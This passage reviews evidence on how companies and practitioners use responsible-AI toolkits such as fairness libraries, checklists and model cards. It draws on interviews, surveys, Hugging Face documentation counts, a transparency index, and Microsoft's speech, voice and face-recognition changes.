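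Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues examined such incentives in a 2021 paper, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. One co-author, Rumman Chowdhury, had led development of Accenture's fairness tool. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues cite the paper among studies in which the pursuit of profit and fast schedules left few resources for responsible AI. They also cite it as observing that responsible-AI jobs are often insecure and that some practitioners avoid the work because other projects have more support.

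### Using a fairness library for the first time

In 2021, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source fairness libraries and used interviews and a survey to find out where the libraries fell short of practitioners' needs. The 2026 review lists their study among several in which prospective users of these libraries didn't understand important differences between the measures. One such difference is between disparate impact, which compares selection rates, and equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. In the original loan model, group B's selection rate is 60% of group A's, but its true positive rate is 90% of group A's, so an analyst who confuses the two measures could badly misjudge the model.

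In 2022, Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try two fairness libraries, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, because people may misremember how they used a library or overstate how carefully they did it. All 11 had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness library. Before the hour-long interview, each built a model from the records of about 650 Portuguese pupils to help teachers decide who should get extra tutoring. During the interview, they explored both libraries, chose one, and tried to use it on their own model while thinking aloud.

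Nine participants assumed sex was a sensitive characteristic, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such information. Doing so can make results more unequal, and none of the seven considered whether other columns might reveal the same information.

Some participants also changed the problem to suit the software. Seven had built models that predict a number, such as a grade, and five of them switched to predicting a category after they saw that both libraries support categories better. One said the change made it easier to follow Fairlearn's example code. But the change could matter a great deal to a school, because a prediction of "pass" or "fail" doesn't distinguish a pupil who will narrowly fail from one who will fail badly and needs more help.

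Most participants then copied code from the libraries' examples. Only one tried to think through the implications of the choice of measure or sensitive characteristic. Several had said earlier that they would want to consult experts in education or law, but none were available in the session, and they continued without them.

The hour-long limit may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would do the same at work. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution. The participants were also beginners, so the study can't measure how often experienced users make these mistakes, though it does show that a library can run correctly and produce a plausible chart for someone who has misunderstood the problem.

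In 2023, Agathe Balayn and colleagues asked whether fairness toolkits encouraged a "checkbox culture". According to the 2026 review, they found that many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to justify calling a model fair. The review describes a similar problem with software that explains predictions. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour.

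### When a tool helped

The clearest account of good use comes from *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 13 practitioners from seven organisations about adapting a fairness checklist to their work. One practitioner, who managed data scientists at a consultancy that built health models, had used Deon, DrivenData's ethics checklist. The manager's team usually discussed its checklist during a half-day meeting at the start of a project, or in a separate meeting, and added healthcare-specific items, such as rules on sharing patients' information.

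This discussion was useful again later. When someone asked why a model included race or gender, the manager's team could refer to its earlier decision that it needed this information to measure differences between groups. The team had talked through the question before anyone had to write code under pressure. Most of the beginners who tried the fairness libraries had removed or ignored such information.

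Nur Yildirim and colleagues studied the use of Google's *People + AI Guidebook* in 2023. According to the 2026 review, practitioners said the guidebook revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. The small experiments on datasheets and sticky stories found something similar, but this study looked at people's ordinary work.

Adapting a tool to a workplace can also go wrong. Madaio and Chen's team cite a group that changed a documentation template to suit one dataset, then reused its version for a second dataset that seemed similar. That version left out sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. The original template would at least have prompted the group to consider them.

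In the better episodes, people discussed what a tool's questions meant for their own product while they could still change their plans. In the worse ones, somebody accepted a default or an example without asking whether it fitted. Whether people had this discussion may matter more than the type of tool. A team could have it by meeting to choose measures before using a fairness library, and could miss it if one person completed a checklist alone the day before launch.

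The comparison has a weakness, though. The health team's manager had experience, colleagues and several projects to learn from, while the people using the libraries were beginners with an hour and an unfamiliar dataset. The researchers also watched the beginners make mistakes but relied on the manager's account of the team's success, and nobody checked whether the team's models treated patients any better.

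### Why people with a tool still fail to act

Deadlines are the most obvious obstacle. One participant in the 2020 checklist study said, "I get paid to go fast," and added that competitors released something every week. Another said that even among people who cared about fairness, the first tasks dropped were those outside an official process. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) cites four earlier studies to support its warning that practitioners may misuse or ignore tools that don't fit their workflows and their organisation's incentives.

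The person who runs a tool often isn't the one who decides what to do about the result. Fairness libraries and many checklists are meant mainly for data scientists. But the practitioners who discussed adapting the checklist in 2024 mostly thought product or project managers should adapt it, since they already handled legal requirements. They were less sure who should judge whether an item was complete. One said nobody clearly owned the checklist, so it didn't improve. Another liked an item about who would gain or lose power from a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it.

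Support from senior executives can change this quickly. A participant in the 2020 study described a chief technology officer telling staff they needed to think about ethics. "And that was magic," the participant said, because someone with authority had asked for it. But the participant could only write a list of questions and hope managers would get a thousand people to use it.

Raising a problem can also be risky. With no official point at which to object, the same participant had to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" and felt they had done so too often already. Some wanted to speak up more but worried that it would hurt their chances of promotion. Another participant described senior employees urging a room full of junior designers to act ethically and not worry about their careers, advice that is easier for senior employees to follow.

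A 2023 study by Sanna Ali and colleagues, cited in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), calls people who promote ethics inside companies "ethics entrepreneurs" and finds that they often have only a partial connection to the company's main decisions. The study's title refers to "the individualization of risk", meaning that the person who raises a problem bears the risk of doing so. A fairness library can't protect that person's job, though it may give them better evidence.

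Practitioners often do responsible-AI work on top of their existing jobs. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) describes practitioners who take on "bridging" roles outside their job descriptions. The 2026 review links this extra work with burnout and reports that people who do it often have time only for superficial tests. Start-ups tend to offer even less support because they are struggling to survive and rarely have a specialist team.

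A participant in the 2020 study recalled a similar obstacle with accessibility, when teams used to release products despite known problems. After the company introduced formal checks, a single person could ask for a review, and teams now "definitely block shipping" if they find a problem. The checks mattered because the company had agreed to delay products that failed them. Workers who wanted a "big red button" for fairness were asking for the same power to stop a release.

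Practitioners in the reviewed studies used four main arguments to win more support from their managers: the work could take less effort, it would protect profits and reputation in the long run, customers wanted it, and the law required it or soon would. The profit argument gives managers a reason to support the work only as long as fairness is profitable.

The legal argument seems stronger, but it doesn't guarantee good work either. The review found that organisations in finance, recruitment and healthcare, which already have laws on privacy and discrimination, often required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. A bank, for example, might have a policy and perhaps a software library, but leave the testing to an analyst who had to teach herself statistics before the next release.

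### A trend across 161 studies

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues reports considerable progress. In studies from before 2022, practitioners knew little about fairness libraries such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and researchers often introduced them to a tool they had never used or heard of. Since 2023, according to the review, practitioners have been "actively adopting and adapting" these libraries.

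Earlier studies described developers discovering bias by accident or discussing it casually, while more recent ones describe regular procedures, specialist jobs and review committees. One recent study found that fairness testing had become habitual for some developers, especially where their employers supported it. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

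The same review describes obstacles that have hardly changed. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. More than 120 find that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 100 find that tools and guidelines are too abstract for practitioners' work. For instance, a team building a chatbot needs to judge whole conversations, which libraries designed for decisions like loan approvals can't do.

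Only 54 of the papers appeared before 2023, so at least 67 of the 107 later ones must report low priority. Most of the recent papers therefore describe a problem that greater use of toolkits hasn't solved. Toolkit use can grow while the problem persists, because a company can install a free library without giving anyone more time, training or authority.

### How far to trust the trend

Two of the studies behind the claim of growing adoption are weaker evidence than the review suggests. The review cites the 2022 think-aloud study as evidence that practitioners weren't familiar with fairness libraries, but the researchers had recruited only people who had never used one.

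The other is the 2024 checklist study. According to the review, it showed that practitioners "actively customized checklist items and integrated them into existing workflows", a notable shift from earlier years. But the researchers had asked all 13 participants to customise the checklist during the interview. Only three had used it before, and the rest were mostly describing how they would adapt it. The study shows that people can imagine fitting a checklist into their work, and that a few have tried.

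The kinds of people who took part in these studies may also have changed. Earlier studies often recruited general developers and showed them a new tool. By 2023 companies had created more specialist jobs, and some researchers interviewed people in those jobs. A fairness specialist is likely to know a fairness library, so if researchers talk to more specialists, reported use will rise even if ordinary developers behave as before. The growth of specialist jobs is a real change, but a smaller one than widespread adoption.

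Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 in 2023, and they described a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is the most persuasive comparison in the review because a change in recruitment can't explain the result. The practitioners may still have learned what researchers like to hear, and the finding concerns their attitudes, not their use of toolkits.

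Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which have the usual limits of self-reporting. Many participants volunteered or came through researchers' contacts, which probably favours people who care about the subject. They were also mostly Western. The review reports that 130 papers included people from the United States and nine included people from Asia, though another passage gives the American share as only 38%. Either way, the trend may not hold in China or India.

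The reviewers have a stake in the subject. Five of the nine work for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft created Fairlearn and publishes the fairness checklist. All nine have written studies of the kind they were reviewing, and they started their search from 45 papers they already knew. Microsoft also employed four of the five researchers on Holstein's study and all four on the 2024 checklist study.

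Microsoft publishes toolkits, yet its own researchers have reported that practitioners misuse tools, that deadlines keep them from acting on good intentions, and that companies may adopt procedures for show. The 2026 review also calls for regulation that makes companies act on the risks they find. Working for a toolkit maker may affect which questions researchers ask more than what answers they get. Someone whose job is to improve tools has more reason to ask what would make a checklist useful than whether a company should stop selling a product.

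The increase in awareness seems real, since studies with different methods found it. Toolkit use probably increased too, but interviews can't show by how much. The trend also applies mainly to models like the bank's. Most of the studies up to August 2025 were about predictive AI, so they provide little evidence about how developers use guardrail models. The reviewers call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

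### Whether there is a gap between principle and practice

In a November 2026 preprint, Do-Ngoc and Carmel question an assumption in much of this research, that a company starts with principles and then fails to put them into practice. They interviewed 14 people from policing, business, research and survivor support who worked on AI systems for combating human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field believes in its purpose, so commercial pressure or a lack of concern can't easily explain all the differences among the interviewees.

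They still disagreed about what responsible work required, even when they shared the aim of helping exploited people. One participant's organisation ran a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation. It had no user accounts, didn't collect internet addresses, and included a button for leaving quickly, because an abuser might be watching. An investigator who used data from the dark web thought that protecting data at all costs hindered the search for victims.

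Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four stages at which an ethical concern can disappear. The bank examples show how these stages might apply to a loan model.

| Stage | What happened in anti-trafficking work | What could happen at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | An investigator had little to say when asked about racial profiling | The analyst doesn't realise that postcodes can reveal race |
| Judgement | A participant in a commercial firm said that revenue had to come first | Managers know about the wrongful refusals but prefer to launch on time |
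| Action | A developer had no resources to work with the tool's intended users | The analyst can't change the cut-off |
| Building and maintenance | Some tools fell out of use after staff left | The bank corrects the model, then loses the correction when it retrains |

These stages need different remedies. A checklist might help the analyst notice the postcode, but it wouldn't give her authority over the cut-off. Training managers in ethics wouldn't help much if they already understood the harm and had chosen to accept it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people were better able to act when they had spare time and resources, experience of more than one kind of organisation, and a clear mandate. One researcher, for example, could refuse to share victims' records with the police because protecting victims was the unit's official job.

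Their argument complicates the idea of a gap between principles and practice but doesn't refute it. The developer who wanted to work with users but couldn't afford to had a principle and was unable to act on it, which is what earlier researchers meant by a gap. The idea fits less well when people disagree about what a principle requires, or learn what it requires only while building something. Fourteen interviews in an unusual field can show that this happens but not how often. The researchers also didn't watch the systems being built or study anyone using a corporate toolkit.

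One case suggests that toolkits tend to miss decisions not to collect data. A team building a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff liked the idea, but the team left the photographs out because it decided they could put workers in danger. A fairness library can't measure the effect of data that nobody collected, and the standard model card has no heading for omitted data. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that teams also record the options they rejected and why, so that someone who later proposes adding photographs will know about the danger.

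## How widely the tools are used: surveys and public repositories

Surveys reach more people than interviews, which can show why a team ignored a fairness library but not how many teams did. The 28 survey papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed averaged 201 respondents, though a few very large samples raise that average.

Survey answers may depend on who responds. If a researcher asks whether a bank tests its loan models for fairness, the chief executive may say yes because he remembers approving a policy, while the analyst may recall that she last ran a fairness library a year ago. Public model cards and code don't rely on memory, but banks seldom publish theirs, so the surveys and the public material describe mostly different organisations.

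### What executives report

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of senior executives at 1,000 companies in 20 countries, conducted in February and March 2024. The companies had annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more, and the executives had to know how their company made decisions about responsible AI. A recruitment firm found respondents through channels such as LinkedIn and rewarded them for taking part. The questionnaire defined responsible AI as building and using AI "with good intention to empower employees and businesses" and with fair and positive effects on customers and society.

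The researchers gave each company two scores out of 100, one for organisational maturity and one for operational maturity. Organisational maturity covers areas such as policies, training and support from leaders. Operational maturity covers specific measures, such as reducing bias or testing a system against attacks.

| Level | Organisational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.0% of companies | 9.3% |
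| Assessing | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 8.9% | 0.8% |

Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies plan better than they execute. This is probably true, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. On organisational questions, a company could earn 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, depending on how far it had got. On operational questions, it earned 100 for a fully implemented measure and 0 for anything less. A company that was halfway through everything would score 50 on the first scale and 0 on the second.

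The average operational score of about 35 means that the average company claimed to have fully put in place about a third of the measures the survey asked it about. But the survey asked only about risks that the executive had already called relevant. Only 29% chose discrimination and fairness, compared with 51% for privacy and data governance, so the survey can't show what the other 71% do about fairness. A bank could score 100 by naming privacy as its only risk and reporting that it had fully put in place every privacy measure, even if nobody had ever tested its loan model for bias. Companies that named more risks also tended to score lower.

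Accenture paid for the work and employed four of the seven researchers. It sells advice on responsible AI, so it benefits if companies seem to need help. The executives had the opposite incentive, to make their companies look good, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the answers.

Bughin (2024), in *Doing versus Saying*, also found that only a "fringe" of large global firms had extensively turned principles into routine practice. Bughin, a former senior partner at McKinsey, found that social pressure was associated with designing responsible-AI practices but not with carrying them out, while competitive pressure was associated with carrying them out. If the link with social pressure is causal, scandals like those of 2018 would lead mainly to new principles, as critics of ethics washing would expect. But companies that face public criticism may differ from others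 in ways that also explain the result.

The most recent large survey, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), was run with McKinsey in 2024 and again in 2025. It covered business leaders, none of them from China. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 means a company is still integrating responsible-AI practices and 3 means all the necessary ones are in place, the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. The share of companies without any responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. That figure comes from a question about the policies' effects, which executives could answer by saying their company had no such policies, so it doesn't show what the other 89% had written down.

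The share of leaders who considered equity and fairness a relevant risk, however, fell from 34% to 30%, and the share whose companies were actively working to reduce that risk fell from 29% to 22%. Over the same year, the share working to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Companies seem to be adopting policies while paying less attention to fairness, the problem that the toolkits of 2018 addressed. Generative AI may be part of the reason, since a company is embarrassed immediately when its chatbot invents facts.

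The same survey gives reason to doubt what executives say their policies achieve. A quarter of executives said in 2025 that responsible-AI policies had reduced incidents, up from 17% the year before. But the share of companies reporting any AI incident stayed at 8%, and among those companies, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The policies may have prevented a larger rise, or companies with policies may have become better at noticing incidents.

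Other figures suggest that many of the policies are thin. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, which developed the initiative with UNESCO, reports that only 13% of them align their AI strategy with a formal framework. This figure and Stanford's could both be right, because the samples differ and a one-page internal policy would count only in Stanford's survey. The consultancy BCG, which also sells advice on responsible AI, described most companies in its 2025 survey as adopting it in a "surface-level manner". In 2021, BCG had judged in *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* that 55% of organisations were less mature than they believed.

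### What practitioners report

Surveys of the people who build AI are smaller. In *Technical challenges and perception*, Oldfield (2023) repeated a questionnaire that Holstein and colleagues had given to 267 practitioners, to see what had changed. Asked how much their team currently prioritised fairness, 21% of respondents in the original survey said a lot or a great deal and 36% said not at all. In Oldfield's survey, 45% said their team prioritised it and 10% said it didn't.

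Only 21 people answered the survey, which Oldfield had advertised to more than 2,000, so it is weak evidence of rapid progress. The 10% represents two people. Even if the 21 had been a random sample, the true figure behind the 45% could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. Half of the respondents worked at firms with fewer than 250 employees, while the original survey had reached more people at very large companies.

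In both surveys, about 30% of respondents said their teams had measures for monitoring fairness. If the rise in priority was real, it hadn't led more teams to adopt such measures. About 68% said they cared about fairness because they wanted to avoid breaking the law, 60% because they felt an ethical responsibility, and 58% because they wanted to avoid a public-relations disaster.

Oldfield's most useful finding may be that some practitioners refused to answer her survey, telling her that their employer might not like it, but filled in a more general one she was running at the same time. Holstein's team had encountered the same fear. People at companies with something to hide are probably the most reluctant to reply, which would make the industry look better than it is. Anonymity doesn't completely solve this, because an employee may not trust it.

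### Which parts of a model card people fill in

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, provides a standard format for model cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used a program to identify the sections in each card by keyword.

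| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most people who write a card describe how they trained the model. Far fewer describe how well it works or where it fails, which is what someone deciding whether to use it most needs to know. Only about 7% of all models on the site, with or without a card, had a section on limitations.

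A heading also doesn't guarantee useful content. Thirty percent of the limitations sections discussed problems with the data, and these sections appeared in about 5% of all cards. Evaluation sections tended to give one figure for the whole test set, which can hide gaps like the loan model's, although the original model-card proposal recommended reporting results by group.

Software can raise a section's completion rate by inserting text automatically. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 had text matching what two model-building programs insert, so at most 97 people or teams had written the section themselves. Liang and colleagues welcome the automatic text, saying it makes developers more aware of their models' carbon emissions, though it may do so only for developers who read their own cards.

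These data are four years old, and the site has grown enormously since. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a much smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, covering different kinds of model. More than 90% described the model's architecture and the measures used to evaluate it, about 60% described unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered how to interpret the model's decisions. The 90% isn't evidence of improvement on the 15% from 2022, because 100 selected cards are a poor guide to the many thousands that hobbyists upload. As in the older data, though, the cards covered technical facts more often than warnings.

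Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou published a parallel study of 7,433 dataset cards in 2024. Popularity made an even larger difference here. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. People wrote most about the datasets' contents and file organisation, and least in the section on what to consider before using the data, which is meant to cover biases and social effects.

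Counting the headings in documentation is easier than judging its quality, which takes human readers. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024), Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues assessed the documentation of 25 datasets from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, against standards from archives and libraries. They concluded that machine-learning researchers struggle to apply those standards. They also had trouble applying the standards themselves, partly because the same words mean different things in the two fields.

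### Whether a card brings more downloads

Popular models have better cards, but this may be because large laboratories have both more users and more time to write. To test whether cards themselves increase downloads, Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 fairly popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote the cards, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare the change in downloads over the three weeks before and after the cards were added with the change for 92 similar models that they left alone.

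They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, while those of the comparison models rose by 2.4%, so the estimated effect was slightly below zero. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 47%, and the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues describe the overall result as a moderate increase and suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both batches, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. With so few models, one or two that happened to become popular could have produced much of the 29%. The larger batch showed no effect, so it seems better to treat the question as open.

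Downloads are also an odd measure of success for a document meant to include warnings. If a card includes a warning that a model isn't suitable for diagnosis, fewer downloads by hospitals would be a good result. The experiment didn't test whether writing a card changes the model. The employee wrote the cards after other people had finished the models, so no developer had the chance to notice a problem and fix it.

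### Fairness libraries in public code

Public code that calls a fairness library is evidence that someone has used it. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, the 2025 study of 13 such libraries, narrowed 1,885 candidate projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to 204 for analysis. Some people were using the libraries to learn about fairness and others to solve real problems. Many ran into errors or asked for advice, which is consistent with the trouble beginners had in the think-aloud sessions.

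Such a project may be a student's homework, though, and it doesn't show whether anyone acted on the result. The count also excludes all private code.

Download counts for the libraries include private users, but they also include automated downloads. A bank whose system reinstalls its software every night could download a library 365 times a year for one analyst who might never open it, while another bank could download it once and share the copy with fifty analysts. A sudden rise in downloads may mean only that a popular program has started to install the library automatically.

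Release records show whether anyone still maintains the software. Fairlearn had reached version 0.13 by the time *RISED* tested it in 2026, so its contributors kept working on it well after Microsoft's 2020 white paper. Maintenance matters to a bank choosing a library because abandoned code eventually stops working with newer software. But release records don't show how widely a library is used, since a well-maintained library can have few users and old systems can keep running abandoned code for years.

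### What the largest developers disclose

Hobbyists write many of the cards on Hugging Face, so the Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better test of the companies that publish toolkits. It scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including information about training data, the model itself and its effects. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in the latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covered 13 companies.

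The fall of 17 points overstates the decline. The researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025, so a company could lose points while disclosing the same information. They also added four companies that scored badly: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without these four, the average would be about 50. But some of the decline looks real. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before.

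Companies that publish toolkits don't reliably disclose much about their own models. IBM, which created AI Fairness 360, scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. But Google, whose researchers helped to invent model cards, and Amazon, which sells SageMaker Clarify, scored nothing on the indicators for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Meta, which publishes Llama Guard, lost 29 points in a year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. IBM's score supports this, since it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM sells mostly to other businesses, and such companies disclose much more according to the index, perhaps because their customers ask for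 it.

The researchers come from several universities, including Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. One of them, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the team had finalised the scores by then and that he took no further part.

A low score shows only that a company disclosed little. Google, for example, may test its models thoroughly and keep the results to itself. A company can also earn points by disclosing its practices without changing them. The index's questions about a model's impact after release come closest to measuring the last level of effect, what happens to people. All 13 companies disclosed little or nothing about the effects of their models on society.

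### Where the surveys and the traces disagree

The sources disagree most about skills. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, 79% of executives said their company had enough people who could reduce AI's technical risks, but most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners lacked expertise or training. Executives' answers can also depend on how a question is worded. In Stanford's 2024 survey, 51% named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, and 59% did in 2025. Executives may find it easier to admit to an obstacle than to a shortage of competent staff.

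Executives and practitioners also seem to disagree about how much fairness matters. Around three in ten executives called it a relevant risk in both large surveys, while practitioners in Oldfield's small sample gave it more priority than their predecessors had. The practitioners' answers are weaker evidence, because people who answer a survey about fairness tend to care about it.

Testing is harder to compare. Most executives surveyed in 2025 said their companies were actively reducing the risk of inaccuracy, but in 2022 only 15% of public model cards had an evaluation section. These findings could both be accurate, because a large company can test a model and publish nothing, while a hobbyist can upload a model without testing it. The transparency index covers large companies, but it measures only what they publish.

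A survey could close much of this gap by asking an executive and several engineers at the same company the same questions, then checking the answers against the company's logs. At the bank, this would mean asking whether anyone tests each loan model for fairness before release, and counting how many of last year's releases have a test on file. Outsiders can't do this without the company's permission, but a regulator or auditor often could.

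## What company records show

Between 2020 and 2022, Microsoft and Twitter changed several AI products and published accounts of how they did it. These accounts provide evidence of the fourth level of effect, changes to the product itself, which interviews and surveys rarely do. The cause of the changes is less clear. Academics, users and legislators were criticising both companies at the time, so the companies might have changed the products without the toolkits.

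### Microsoft's rules for its own teams

Microsoft published the second version of its *Responsible AI Standard* (Microsoft, 2022) in June 2022, having used the first version internally since autumn 2019. According to Microsoft's reference guide, more than 30 people wrote the second version, including lawyers, designers and engineers. The Standard has 17 goals, most of which include steps that product teams must take. It recommends toolkits for meeting these goals but does not require them. For instance, a team that has to measure differences between groups should use Fairlearn "if appropriate for the system".

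Suppose Microsoft were building the bank's loan model. The team would use the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* that Microsoft (2022) released with the Standard, and would go through roughly these steps.

1. Early in the project, it lists the people the model might affect, with the possible benefits and harms, and describes predictable failures such as wrongful refusals.
2. It reports the model to the Office of Responsible AI, a central policy team, because anything that could affect access to credit counts as a "Sensitive Use".
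3. It gets its reviewers' approval before development starts.
4. It chooses which groups to compare and sets the largest difference it will accept between the rates at which they get loans.
5. It tests the model, tries to reduce the differences, and documents any factors that it thinks justify the rest.
6. It tells customers about differences that remain.

This is more demanding than a checklist such as Deon, which leaves the choice of measure to its user. But the team sets its own limit, and exceeding it doesn't automatically stop a release. For sign-off, the template requires at minimum that the project's own manager confirm the form is complete. The stronger checks come from the reviewers, who can withhold approval, and the Office of Responsible AI, which can add requirements for a sensitive use. Neither document shows how often they have done so.

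### A gap in speech recognition that outsiders found

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The error rate was the number of words a system replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. Microsoft's system was the most accurate of the five, but its error rate was 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. A transcript with an error rate above 0.5 would be more or less useless. Averaged across the five systems, the error rate was above 0.5 for 23% of the recordings of Black speakers, but only 1.6% of the recordings of white speakers.

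In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) admitted that its tests before release hadn't adequately covered the ways people from different backgrounds and regions speak. The study that prompted the changes came from researchers outside the company and appeared in March 2020. Microsoft reported that it then hired a sociolinguist, tried to collect more varied speech, and later wrote the pattern it had followed into the second version of the Standard.

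Koenecke and colleagues submitted their study in October 2019, and it appeared when the first version of the Standard was only a few months old. The case therefore doesn't show that the Standard would have failed to catch the gap.

It is also unclear how far Microsoft closed the gap, because its account gives no later error rates. Microsoft's undated page *Speech-to-text fairness information* introduces an assessment by age and gender, although the 2020 study was about race. *Dialect Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, a student poster by Gregg, Aryal and Washington (2026), still found a statistically significant difference in Microsoft's error rates between standard and African American English. The standard English recordings came from Common Voice, which consists mostly of people reading aloud, so differences other than dialect could explain part of the result.

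*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 tests of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. Their average error rate was also higher for African American speakers (20%) than for white speakers (15%). Each group had only four speakers, who read words from a list, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020.

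In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 speech models released between 2021 and 2025 and found the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents hadn't reliably shrunk. One was WavLM, a Microsoft research model from December 2021. The only English transcription benchmark its makers had used wasn't designed to cover different accents. They apparently didn't apply the lesson Microsoft had drawn from the 2020 study, though WavLM isn't the product the company set out to repair.

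### Synthetic voices and emotion reading

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds almost identical to a particular person's. By Microsoft's account, its Sensitive Uses review led the company to restrict who could use the service, define acceptable uses, and add technical checks that the speaker was actively taking part. Microsoft doesn't mention any outside complaint about this product, so it is the best of the company's examples of a procedure changing a product, though the procedure was a compulsory review, not a library or checklist that a team could ignore. Microsoft also had its own reasons to agree to the changes, since fraud by a customer would have embarrassed it.

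The company then applied similar controls to its face-recognition service. Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that new customers would have to apply for access from 21 June 2022. That day it also stopped offering new customers software meant to infer a person's emotions, gender, age, hair or make-up from a photograph. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it.

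Microsoft gave several reasons for the withdrawal: researchers don't agree on what an emotion is, a facial expression may mean different things in different places or groups, and customers could use inferences about emotion to stereotype people or refuse them services. A fairness library couldn't have settled the first problem, because comparing error rates requires knowing the right answers, and nobody has a reliable record of what the people in a photograph were feeling.

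The Standard addresses this problem by requiring a team to show that a system is fit for each intended use. If the evidence goes against a use, the team's options include removing that use from customer materials, fixing the fault and discontinuing the system. Microsoft described the withdrawal as part of bringing its face service into line with these rules.

But activists and academics had been criticising such software for years, as Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for 'responsible AI'* (2022) pointed out. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act 14 months earlier. Outside criticism probably led Microsoft to consider the question, while the Standard gave staff a rule requiring the product's supporters to produce evidence. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have withdrawn the software without that rule.

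The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft kept the same abilities for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* noted that the retirement of emotion inference applied only to the Azure Face service. For other products, Microsoft promised careful analysis, a much weaker commitment. Identity checks also continued. Fortune (2022) reported that companies such as Uber used the technology to confirm that drivers matched their accounts.

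Toolkits played a secondary role in these changes. Microsoft encouraged its face-recognition customers to use Fairlearn to measure the accuracy of identity checks on their own data. It also found that some errors blamed on unfairness were caused by dark or blurred photographs, and it released software to warn customers about poor images. Microsoft acknowledged that such images can be more common in some groups than in others, so a warning might help a customer find the cause of an accuracy gap between groups without closing it.

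### Twitter's cropping algorithm

In 2018, Twitter started using an algorithm to crop photographs. It predicted where people would look first and centred the preview there. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the preview showed a white face instead of a Black one, or a woman's body instead of her head.

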